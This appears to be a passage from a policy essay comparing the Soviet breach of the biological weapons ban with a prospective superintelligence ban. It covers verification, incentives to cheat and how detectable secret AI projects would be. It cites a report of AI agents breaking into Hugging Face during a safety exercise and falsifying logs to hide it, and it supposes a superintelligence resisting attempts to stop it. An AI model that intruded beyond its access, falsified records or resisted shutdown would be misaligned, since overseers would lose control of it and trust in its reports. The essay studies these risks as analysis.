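Good evidence supports the idea that great powers exempt themselves, though some of it concerns the victims rather than the violators. Price writes that after the First World War, states mostly avoided chemical weapons but quietly tolerated their use outside the industrialised, supposedly "civilized" world. He thinks Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s drew a tepid response for that reason. Another essay in War on the Rocks draws on his work and calls the norm conditional, because both the inhibitions and the outside reactions were weaker in the "uncivilized" zones. Its author objects that under such a norm, British lives count for more than Sudanese ones.

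The British statement of October 2026 offers some support for Price's pattern. In it, Britain describes the poisonings in England and the poisoning of Navalny as part of the gravest threat to the chemical weapons treaty. Britain also expresses particular concern about reports of chemical weapons in Sudan, and asks the Sudanese government to finish its own investigation. A British minister will naturally speak first about a death in Britain, and the evidence on Sudan may be thinner, but the difference in tone also fits the pattern.

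Great-power status does less to explain how violators were treated. Iraq fared much worse than Russia, but only after losing a war. South Africa, a party to the Convention from 1975, ran a germ weapons programme in the 1980s and early 1990s. It had neither a Security Council veto nor great-power status to protect it, yet London and Washington also addressed its programme through quiet diplomacy.

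The Krasnoyarsk radar also fits the theory poorly, but in the opposite direction. The Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower, yet it had to give up a huge and costly installation because the United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until it did. In October 1989, Foreign Minister Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Pasechnik defected the same month. Over the next year, Shevardnadze helped deliver the weakened country's false denials about germ weapons, and the arms talks went ahead.

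The Soviet Union's international rank was the same in both disputes, but the evidence was different. The Americans had photographs of the radar that they could show to anyone, and by 1989 they had spent years publicly demanding its removal. The evidence on germ weapons came from one man in hiding. In *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, Farrell and Finnemore (2013) argue that leaks like Chelsea Manning's and Edward Snowden's do harm less by telling people something new than by confirming with documents what they already suspected. Reagan's officials had accused Moscow over germ weapons for years without such confirmation, and when it came, Bush and Thatcher kept it secret.

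So Moscow could bear the consequences of its hypocrisy until Yeltsin ended it. The War on the Rocks essay on hypocrisy questions whether anyone has proved that hypocrisy damages a state's position, and calls the claim an article of faith. The Soviet case gives little reason to disagree. The radar hurt Moscow because another government imposed consequences for it, and being a great power helped mainly by making other governments reluctant to impose them.

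### The Convention after the exposure

Russia's admission in 1992 did not drive other countries out of the treaty. The Convention had 103 parties in 1986 and 184 by December 2022. *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that Comoros and Kiribati became the 188th and 189th in 2025. This gives some support to Price's view that a taboo can survive a violation, since other countries did not rush to follow Moscow's example. But the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia created new states that needed to join treaties, and joining one without inspectors demands almost nothing of a government. The growth shows that countries want to be seen supporting the ban.

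From 1995 the parties also negotiated a protocol, an additional agreement to add the verification measures the treaty lacked. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators when another party had serious suspicions. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials said the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

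That objection has some merit, since even visitors guided by a defector's account found no conclusive proof in Russian plants. But inspections can be useful without being certain to catch a cheat. In the worked example of the breach condition, raising the chance of exposure from 2 in 100 to 20 in 100 raises the gain needed to justify cheating from 2 units to 20. The rejected protocol might well have raised the chance of exposure that much for a programme with dozens of sites.

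About twenty years of deadlock followed, until in December 2022 the Ninth Review Conference created a working group on strengthening the Convention, including verification, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention* reported. At the same conference, Russia repeated its claim that the United States and Ukraine ran secret germ weapons laboratories on Ukrainian soil. It had produced no evidence, and the American delegation walked out after replying. Even then, Russia accused others of breaking the ban without questioning the ban itself.

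The Tenth Review Conference is due in 2027, and a meeting of the parties on 14–16 December 2026 is to fix the dates. The working group has one session left before that meeting, from 7 to 11 December. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates agree that the conference should set up a further group on compliance and verification, open to all parties, but they disagree about what it should do. The United States wants the group to concentrate on the ban itself and the duty to destroy stocks, while many others want verification to cover more of the treaty. In August 2026 the United States also raised questions about the draft's reference to "possible legally-binding measures".

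By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally, but every decision needs consensus. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether they should work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That would be a retreat, because they would be policing the use of biological weapons rather than their possession, although use is at least an event that can be investigated.

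Even if the working group succeeded, change would be slow. Its chairman wants the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect at once, because otherwise they might have to wait for the next conference in 2032, when the Convention will be sixty years old.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the United States had blocked the protocol. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, called the proposal a meaningful opportunity for those who want a stronger treaty.

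Little has followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a long-standing observer of the Convention's meetings, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that no government paper explained the plan. In December the State Department's under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, presented the plan at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He raised verification in his last paragraph, without mentioning AI. Guthrie was more positive in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), reading the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political attention. Russian procedural objections had cut the formal meeting from three days to one.

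Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* examines what such a system could do within the existing rules. Software could compare the declarations with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchases, and look for omissions or sudden changes. For example, a facility that used to publish a lot and then stopped might warrant a question. Human analysts would review each lead, and the government concerned could respond before the matter went to formal consultations. According to the essay, software cannot create inspection powers that the parties have not agreed to.

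By its figures, 113 parties submitted declarations in 2025, and 74 of them kept their reports restricted. That leaves only 39 public reports, from about a fifth of the membership. A system trained on those would focus on the most open countries.

This probably would not have exposed Biopreparat. The Soviet declaration of 1987 listed the army's real sites and misdescribed their work, so comparing addresses would have revealed nothing false. Several of Biopreparat's main institutes were new, so a drop in published papers would not have given them away. Software might have detected the country's growing capacity to produce microbes, but American analysts noticed that without it and could not prove what the capacity was for. If AI makes it easier to find places worth visiting, it will be useful to inspectors, which the Convention still lacks.

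### How much a famous failure can show

People study the Soviet programme because it was such a spectacular breach, so anyone who judges arms control by it will overestimate how often states cheat. Counting other parties helps correct this, but the result depends heavily on which parties are included. The Soviet Union and South Africa are publicly known beyond serious dispute to have run offensive programmes after joining, and they make up about 1 per cent of the 189 parties. That figure understates the risk of cheating, because most of the 189 never had the means or the wish to make such weapons.

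The five permanent members of the Security Council are a more relevant group. One of them, the Soviet Union, is known to have run an offensive programme while a party to the convention, a rate of 20 per cent. If these were five independent trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.5 per cent to 72 per cent. They are not independent, and France and China joined only in 1984, so the uncertainty is greater than even this wide range suggests. If the group is narrowed to the two superpowers that negotiated the text, the rate is one in two.

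These counts also err in the other direction, because they leave out breaches that stayed secret. A list drawn up in 1985 that required firm proof would have omitted Biopreparat, and it is unclear whether a current list should include Russia, which the United States alleges has an offensive programme today. Nobody can say whether the fame of the Soviet case or the omission of undiscovered ones distorts the picture more.

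The table includes only breaches that came to light, so its five cases cannot show how often states cheat. They are more useful for showing what happens around a breach, where the pattern is fairly consistent. Governments that broke a rule usually remained party to it and denied the breach, whether or not the rule had a moral side. Outsiders found radars and fallout by looking, but learned of a hidden stock of poison only from people who knew where it was. The one clear reversal by a great power, at Krasnoyarsk, came when another government had evidence it could publish and was willing to hold up something Moscow wanted. One reversal is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is the best guide these cases offer to what might make a great power stop.

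## Why a government might endorse a superintelligence ban and break it

By early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had endorsed a ban on superintelligence, and Britain had declined to back one. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI systems, so a ban without those two governments would leave the main developers free to continue. The comparison with the Soviet breach therefore depends on the great powers endorsing a ban. If they did, would they have reasons to break it in secret, as the Soviet leaders did in 1971?

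### What governments have said

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and wanted them to begin by November. The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the channel might cover an AI agent that breaks into the other country's computers, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the summit's limited results might already be close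 to the most that US-China relations allow.

The name of the dialogue is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean artificial intelligence in general. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he has told federal agencies to do the same. The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". So the name does not show that the two governments are discussing systems that greatly outperform humans. If a treaty used the term as Trump does, it might apply to ordinary chatbots and not address the systems that worry advocates of a ban.

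On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised independent audits and safeguards against models entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They met officials again on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments limits how capable the models may become.

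On 19 November, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He also said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". Anews reported the speech in *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

He met Xi in Shenzhen that day. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" between them (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human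 control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua, both closer to the event, describes one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

China has asked for more international governance of AI than the United States has, though not for a ban. In September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed an American call to slow AI development and restrict China's access to chips, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Two weeks later, in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, he welcomed the new AI dialogue with the United States and said the United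 Nations should have the central role.

Lawmakers have gone further than governments. More than 70 members of the British parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on some kind of AI safety "pact" in Manchester in November 2027, but according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of a Politico article, few people know what form it would take.

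In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September that would forbid any person or entity to develop superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also proposes making a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy. The bills went to committees and have not become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January.

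### What scientists and AI company staff have asked for

Most of the demand for a ban comes from people who cannot commit a government to one. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. A month earlier, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal from AI company staff, concerns the speed of development rather than a ban.

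Some company leaders have also asked for restraint. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in September 2026, in the essay that Guo criticised. In late November Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry to depart from its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Neither man speaks for a government, and both work for companies still building more capable systems.

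These appeals make it more likely that a government will endorse a ban for the sake of appearances. Brezhnev was under no pressure from voters to sign a treaty on germ weapons, but an American president or a British prime minister might face voters who want a ban on superintelligence. The leader could satisfy them by signing one while the defence ministry argued for keeping a small project going.

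### Who would want a ban

A government might also endorse a ban because it was behind its rivals. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the lead at around six months in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They concede that the United States would give up this lead under their plan. The United States would therefore lose more than China from a ban that froze development, and China would gain time to catch up in chips. If Beijing endorsed the ban, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Chinese leaders feared the technology or only wanted the Americans to stop.

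An American endorsement would be better evidence of sincerity, since the United States would be giving up a lead. But the American government might have already concluded that nobody could build superintelligence soon, just as the White House already thought germ weapons were of little use when Nixon renounced them. Its support for the ban would then last only until its scientists changed their minds.

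### The motives of 1971 compared

A government could expect to gain much more from superintelligence than the Soviet Union could from germ weapons. Some Soviet defence officials doubted in the late 1960s that they were worth having, whereas Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). A superintelligence would also lose less of its value if kept secret. A hidden stock of anthrax deters nobody and is useless until a war, but a hidden superintelligence could design weapons, break into foreign networks and do scientific research every day. Its owners could pass off the results as the work of human experts, at least for a while.

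The size of that gain depends on whether a lead would last. A War on the Rocks essay on monitoring AI argues that rivals can both want early warning of each other's progress if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a large enough lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the country in front has no reason to accept monitoring. Soviet planners never had to consider this, because germ weapons could not have ended the competition with a nuclear-armed United States.

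The United States and China distrust each other at least as much as the United States and the Soviet Union did then. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a system on a stronger one's answers to copy its abilities. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. In November Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again, three days before Trump met Xi. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety is supposed to look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

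The KGB had to tell Soviet scientists, without evidence, that the Americans were still making germ weapons. No one in Beijing or Washington needs to be told that the other side is trying to build the most capable AI it can, because both say so. Nixon could convert the American germ weapons laboratories to cancer research, but after a ban on superintelligence, each side would know that the other still had its engineers, chips and latest models.

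In 1971 the scientist Ovchinnikov and the general Smirnov gained laboratories and offices from the programme they recommended. AI companies have far more money at stake, because their valuations depend on investors expecting further breakthroughs. A ban would threaten that value, and a secret government contract could restore some of it. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would have their own reasons to argue that somebody must keep studying what the enemy might build. The Convention permitted defensive work, which gave Soviet managers their best cover story, and a ban on superintelligence would probably need a similar exception for safety research.

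Unlike Ovchinnikov, who is not known to have told the Politburo that his proposal might destroy the Soviet Union, several people who would profit from superintelligence have said in public that it could end in disaster. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". A political leader who consulted the companies today would hear about the danger as well as the benefits. Under a ban, the leader might not hear about the danger, because the people who joined a secret project would be those who thought the risk acceptable.

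Finke assumes that nobody could switch off a violator's computers from outside. He concludes that the great powers would then face only minor material pressure to comply, and that their main reason to do so would be to protect their reputation. The Soviet case suggests that a violation can do little damage to a state's reputation. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with others, and Finke doubts that a country with advanced AI would still need to trade.

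A government that broke a superintelligence ban could expect a heavier penalty than Moscow received, for two reasons. First, London and Washington could tolerate the Soviet germ programme while they negotiated over Germany, but a government that believed a rival's project might kill its own population as well as the rival's would find it much harder to limit its response to confidential letters. Second, violators could be punished under domestic law, and the American bill sets a maximum of 20 years in prison. If the bill covered government agencies, which the sponsors' summary does not specify, officials running a secret American project could be prosecuted, a risk Smirnov never faced.

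### Adding the danger to the builder

A stored weapon is mainly a danger to people other than its owners. Spores that escaped at Sverdlovsk did kill Soviet citizens, but the harm was limited to one city and some villages, and the army kept control of everything else it owned. A superintelligence, however, might pursue aims that its builders did not intend and resist their attempts to stop it. Scher and colleagues argue that this is a serious risk with present methods, because an AI system's behaviour emerges from automated training rather than from instructions that engineers write line by line. The training adjusts billions of numbers, and no one can reliably tell from them how the system will act in a new situation.

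The breach condition needs another term to allow for this. Let r be the builder's own estimate of the chance of losing control, W the gain if the project succeeds, and L the loss if control fails. As before, p is the chance that others catch the cheat and C the cost of being caught. A state that weighs only costs and benefits will cheat if

(1 − r)W − rL > pC

The left side replaces the simple gain G. It is the value of success multiplied by its probability, minus the loss from failure multiplied by its probability. Rearranging shows how small r has to be:

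r < (W − pC) / (W + L)

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose success is worth 100 units, losing control is worth minus 1,000, and the chance of being caught is one half, with a penalty of 20. The expected penalty is then 10, and cheating is worthwhile if r is below 90/1,100, or about 8 per cent. If the penalty is 200, the expected penalty rises to 100 and cheating is never worthwhile, because even a government certain of keeping control would only break even.

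The size of L matters as much as the penalty. If losing control would cost 10,000 units, the threshold in the first example falls from 8 per cent to just under 1 per cent. People who think the loss could be human extinction would choose a very large L and conclude that almost no government should be tempted. But the formula uses the builder's own estimates, and a leader who thinks of AI as "almost completely good" would use a small r and perhaps a modest L.

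The formula is also too simple in assuming that the penalty applies whatever happens to the project. If other governments discover the project early enough to stop it, the builder incurs C and loses the prize, but also escapes the danger. The condition becomes (1 − p)[(1 − r)W − rL] > pC, and in the first example the threshold drops slightly, to about 7 per cent. If they discover it only after it has succeeded, the builder may be too powerful for anyone to punish. In that case even a heavy penalty does not deter, because C drops out of the condition and the threshold is about 9 per cent whether C was supposed to be 20 or 200.

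### How fear of the rival changes the calculation

So far, a state that keeps the ban loses nothing. A government that suspects its rival of cheating will not see it that way, because it may wake up to find that the rival has won. Let s be the chance that the rival is secretly building, and D the harm of being dominated if it succeeds. In the simplest version, keeping the ban has an expected cost of sD, so the state cheats if

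(1 − r)W − rL > pC − sD

The table uses the earlier invented figures and sets D at 100.

| Chance that the rival is cheating (s) | Cheating pays if r is below (C = 20) | Cheating pays if r is below (C = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | never |
| 25% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 13% | 5% |
| 100% | 17% | 9% |

With the higher penalty, suspicion alone turns a ban that nobody would break into one that a confident government might.

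This version leaves out the chance that the rival's system might also escape. If it might, a state that keeps the ban still risks the loss L, and whether it should cheat depends on how its own project would change that risk. Suppose the rival is certainly building, C is 20, and both sides run the same risk r of losing control. If the state believes its own project would finish first and stop the rival's, cheating only replaces one danger with another of equal size, and it is the better choice for any r below 95 per cent. If the two projects would run side by side, with even odds of winning and either system able to escape, cheating is the better choice only if r is below about 9 per cent.

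The argument that "if we do not build it, they will" relies on the first assumption. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company while warning about the technology, has given roughly this reason for taking part. The assumption is more plausible for the country ahead in a race than for the one behind, and even the country ahead could not know how far a secret rival had got. A government that could not be sure of finishing first should be much more worried about adding a second danger. Frightened leaders might not reason so carefully.

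### The case for expecting a breach

People who expect cheating can point out that the danger to the builder deters only those who believe in it. Leaders would get their estimates of r from scientists who wanted to continue. Soviet advisers had reason to exaggerate the gain from germ weapons, and the staff of a secret AI project would have the same reason to play down the risk of losing control. Secrecy would keep out critics who might correct them. It would probably also raise the true risk, since fewer people would test the system and the staff would rush to finish before anyone noticed.

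Differing estimates of r also make a ban harder to keep. If ten governments honestly estimate r and nine arrive at 20 per cent, the tenth may still arrive at 5 per cent and cheat. Its estimate is the most likely of the ten to be too low, but it determines whether the ban is broken. Few countries could build a superintelligence today, which limits this problem, though each has several agencies and companies that might try to persuade its leaders to cheat.

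A government would more likely build a superintelligence by improving a secret system in stages than by making a single decision. Suppose there are ten stages, each with a 2 per cent chance of losing control. At every stage the leaders could compare the whole prize with the risk of the next stage alone, and on the invented figures of the first example they would go ahead each time. Over all ten stages the chance of losing control is about 18 per cent, more than twice the 8 per cent at which they should have stopped. Soviet leaders would have made the same mistake if they considered the risk of exposure one year at a time.

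The Soviet programme provides the best evidence for this side. The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979 showed the authorities that their secret weapons could harm their own population, but they moved production elsewhere and continued for over a decade. An accident with AI might likewise lead a government to isolate its project better rather than end it. However, the anthrax never threatened the Soviet leaders themselves, so the case cannot establish how they would have treated a danger that did.

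Finally, the definition of superintelligence could make it easier for a government to deny that it was cheating. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the term includes systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Scher and colleagues reserve it for systems substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A government could spend years developing systems that meet the first definition but not the second. The Convention never defined "development," which shows how easily negotiators leave such a gap.

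### The case that danger would make governments comply

The opposing argument is that a government would keep the ban for its own protection. In the formula, a state with a high enough r refrains from building even if nobody could catch it. Scher and colleagues argue that no government should accept even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because nuclear regulators insist on precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They attribute the race among developers who fear catastrophe to a collective action problem, in which each would prefer that all stop but none wants to stop alone. On this view, most governments that understood the danger would want a ban to work and would not wish to cheat.

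That argument did not apply to germ weapons. Brezhnev could expect to be safe from Soviet anthrax if the army handled it properly, but nobody could promise a leader the same about a system that might outwit the people guarding it. An authoritarian leader may have particular reason to worry, since his position depends on nobody else in the country being able to challenge him. Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control is at least consistent with that worry. According to Bessent, as reported by Yeni Şafak, the two governments could discuss uncontrollable AI agents, among other subjects.

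Recent accidents give leaders something concrete to fear. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Those agents were far from superintelligent, and OpenAI could still switch them off. But an official who read the report would learn that a leading company had lost track of its own systems, and would find it hard to defend an r close to zero.

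Powerful governments do not always restrain themselves when they believe in a danger, though. Finke recalls that John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher, and suggests that such convictions led states to accept international nuclear inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those inspectors mainly check countries without nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on enlarging their arsenals for years. They could do so because each trusted itself to control its bombs and distrusted the other. A government confident in its own engineers might think the same way about AI.

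The two arguments are more compatible than their supporters tend to allow. A government with a very low r will be tempted to cheat, and one with a very high r will not, whatever their rivals do. A government in between would keep the ban if it trusted the others to. In the table, with C at 20, a state that puts r at 9 per cent complies when it is sure that its rival does, but cheats once it sees a one in four chance that the rival is building. Scher and colleagues likewise write that all parties will want assurance that nobody else has a secret project. The danger makes governments in this position want to comply, but the ban survives only if they can check on one another.

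On the public evidence of 2026, Washington is closer to the low end. Trump describes the technology as a prize with some faults, and Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead. Chinese officials talk more about security risks, but they are also trying to build their own supply of advanced chips. If either government signed a ban without first changing its mind about the danger, its signature would deserve little more trust than Brezhnev's did on the biological weapons ban.

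Even a sincere signatory might change its mind later, because r would not stay the same. Most proposals for a ban would lift it once researchers know how to control such systems, and safety research would continue in the meantime. As that research succeeded, each government would privately lower its estimate of r. One of them would probably cross its own threshold before the others agreed that the danger had passed, giving it reason to start building while they still kept their word.

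## How hard a secret superintelligence project would be to hide

A government that would keep a superintelligence ban only if its rivals did too needs a way to detect cheating. Outsiders suspected the Soviet breach for years but could not prove it, largely because a biological weapons plant looks much like a vaccine plant. An AI project as large as today's largest would be much easier to spot than a germ laboratory. But nobody knows how large a dangerous project would have to be, and the necessary size is probably shrinking. The project might also finish before anyone had gathered enough evidence to show a breach.

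### The two projects side by side

The table compares the Soviet programme with a secret AI project that used today's methods. The estimate of how many people have the necessary skills comes from Scher and colleagues.

| | Soviet programme | Secret superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| Physical size | 40 to 50 sites under several ministries | Thousands of chips, in one large building or several |
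| Power use | Probably no more than ordinary factories and laboratories | Hundreds of megawatts on today's largest scale, but possibly far less |
| Special equipment | Growth vessels, sealed laboratories and test chambers, mostly with medical uses | Advanced AI chips, which few companies can make |
| Civilian twin | Vaccine, antibiotic and animal-feed plants | Commercial data centres with the same chips |
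| Insiders | 30,000 to 40,000 on Biopreparat's payroll, few of whom officially knew the purpose | Thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills; one project might need far fewer |
| What an inspector must establish | That the owners mean to make weapons | How much computing the chips have done, and for what |

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest AI data centre in operation. Its capacity of about 946 megawatts is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites can photograph the heavy power lines and extensive cooling equipment that such a site needs, but the images don't show what the chips are doing. American analysts had good photographs of the military institute at Sverdlovsk in the 1970s, but the photographs were also consistent with a lawful laboratory.

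A forbidden project might also be much smaller. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At half that speed, 10²⁴ operations would take one chip about 63 years, or 250 chips about three months. Those 250 chips would draw well under a megawatt, a normal load for an office block or a small factory. Power lines and satellite images can therefore help to find a project on the scale of Colossus 2, but enforcing a limit this low would require counting the chips.

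### How fast the necessary computing power falls

Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI systems, so the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that it falls about threefold each year. This corresponds to halving about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the computing power needed would fall about 6-fold at the slow end of that range and about 150-fold at the fast end.

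| Halving time | Fall in one year | Fall in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | about 20 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | about 180 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | about 4,100 times |

The estimate comes from language models built between 2012 and 2023, so it may not describe 2026 well, and progress is uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer design that most language models now use, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A ban might slow progress by reducing the number of people working on it. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a limit that negotiators thought safe at signing would be about twenty times too high five years later.

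Published civilian research would make a secret AI project easier to hide each year, even if none of the researchers wanted to help anyone cheat. The Soviet programme had no comparable trend to help it. According to Davis, its leaders wanted smaller production units that inspectors could not identify, but they had to plan for them deliberately.

### Why some weapons are easier to control

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, but governments have still managed to limit many weapons. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, tries to explain which ones, and argues that agreement depends on two properties of a technology.

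They call one of these distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the military version looks different, comes from different factories, sits in different places and takes a long time to convert. The other is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. When the technology is everywhere, each close look exposes more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. The combinations give four outcomes:

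| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few other uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Many other uses | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements with limited inspections or none | Drones, cyber weapons and, since 1970, space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". A government there needs intrusive inspections to trust its rival, but is unwilling to let the rival's inspectors in.

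A technology can become easier to control, as long-range missiles did. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them and asked to inspect missile sites and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for both purposes. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still launched from large, well-known centres. American officials could now tell the missiles from the space rockets at a distance, so they stopped asking for inspections and the two sides reached agreement.

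The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79 but failed to reach an agreement. One difficulty was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve this problem but would create "an unacceptable risk" to other secrets.

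Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, dividing some into periods to get 29 cases, and judge that 23 of these strongly support it. They assigned the scores themselves, and political reasons can also explain several of the failures, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, especially for missiles and satellites, which the same two governments negotiated over in the same decade.

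### Applying the theory to germs and AI

Vaynman and Volpe place biology in the dead zone from 1953, when molecular biology began to spread through medicine and industry. The Convention is the only agreement they find there, and they count it as support for their theory because it has no means of verification. Their theory also fits the Soviet case and the later dispute over visits to American drug companies.

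But they give chemical technology the same scores as modern biology. In both fields, military work is hard to tell apart from civilian work, and the military uses are narrow while the civilian ones are very wide. They still put chemicals in the more hopeful group with nuclear material, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors who can arrive at short notice. These two properties alone therefore cannot explain why the germ weapons ban has no inspectors. Governments chose to have inspections for chemicals, and might have done the same for germs.

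The two authors expect efforts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges", because military AI will look like civilian AI unless inspectors can study its inner workings, and because AI will soon be part of almost everything that armies and companies do. They suggest that governments instead regulate behaviour and respond to harmful acts when they see them, and they accept that this means acting only after the damage is done. That might be tolerable for a drone attack, but it is no use against a system that nobody could stop once it existed.

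This argument applies less directly to a superintelligence ban than to a treaty on military AI. Under the Convention, an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory's owners intend. A superintelligence ban would forbid anyone, including companies, from building it. If negotiators expressed the ban as a limit on computing, inspectors would need to measure how much computing had taken place, and its purpose would matter much less. This would move AI out of the dead zone and closer to warships and tanks, where cheating is easier to recognise but inspectors still see too much. That would hold only while the amount of computing remained a fair guide to how dangerous the resulting system was.

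Past agreements offer little evidence on whether a limit of this kind can work. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that serve only as components of weapons, such as microprocessors, from their study. They note that no international agreement has limited the technologies they excluded, though governments also had less reason to want one.

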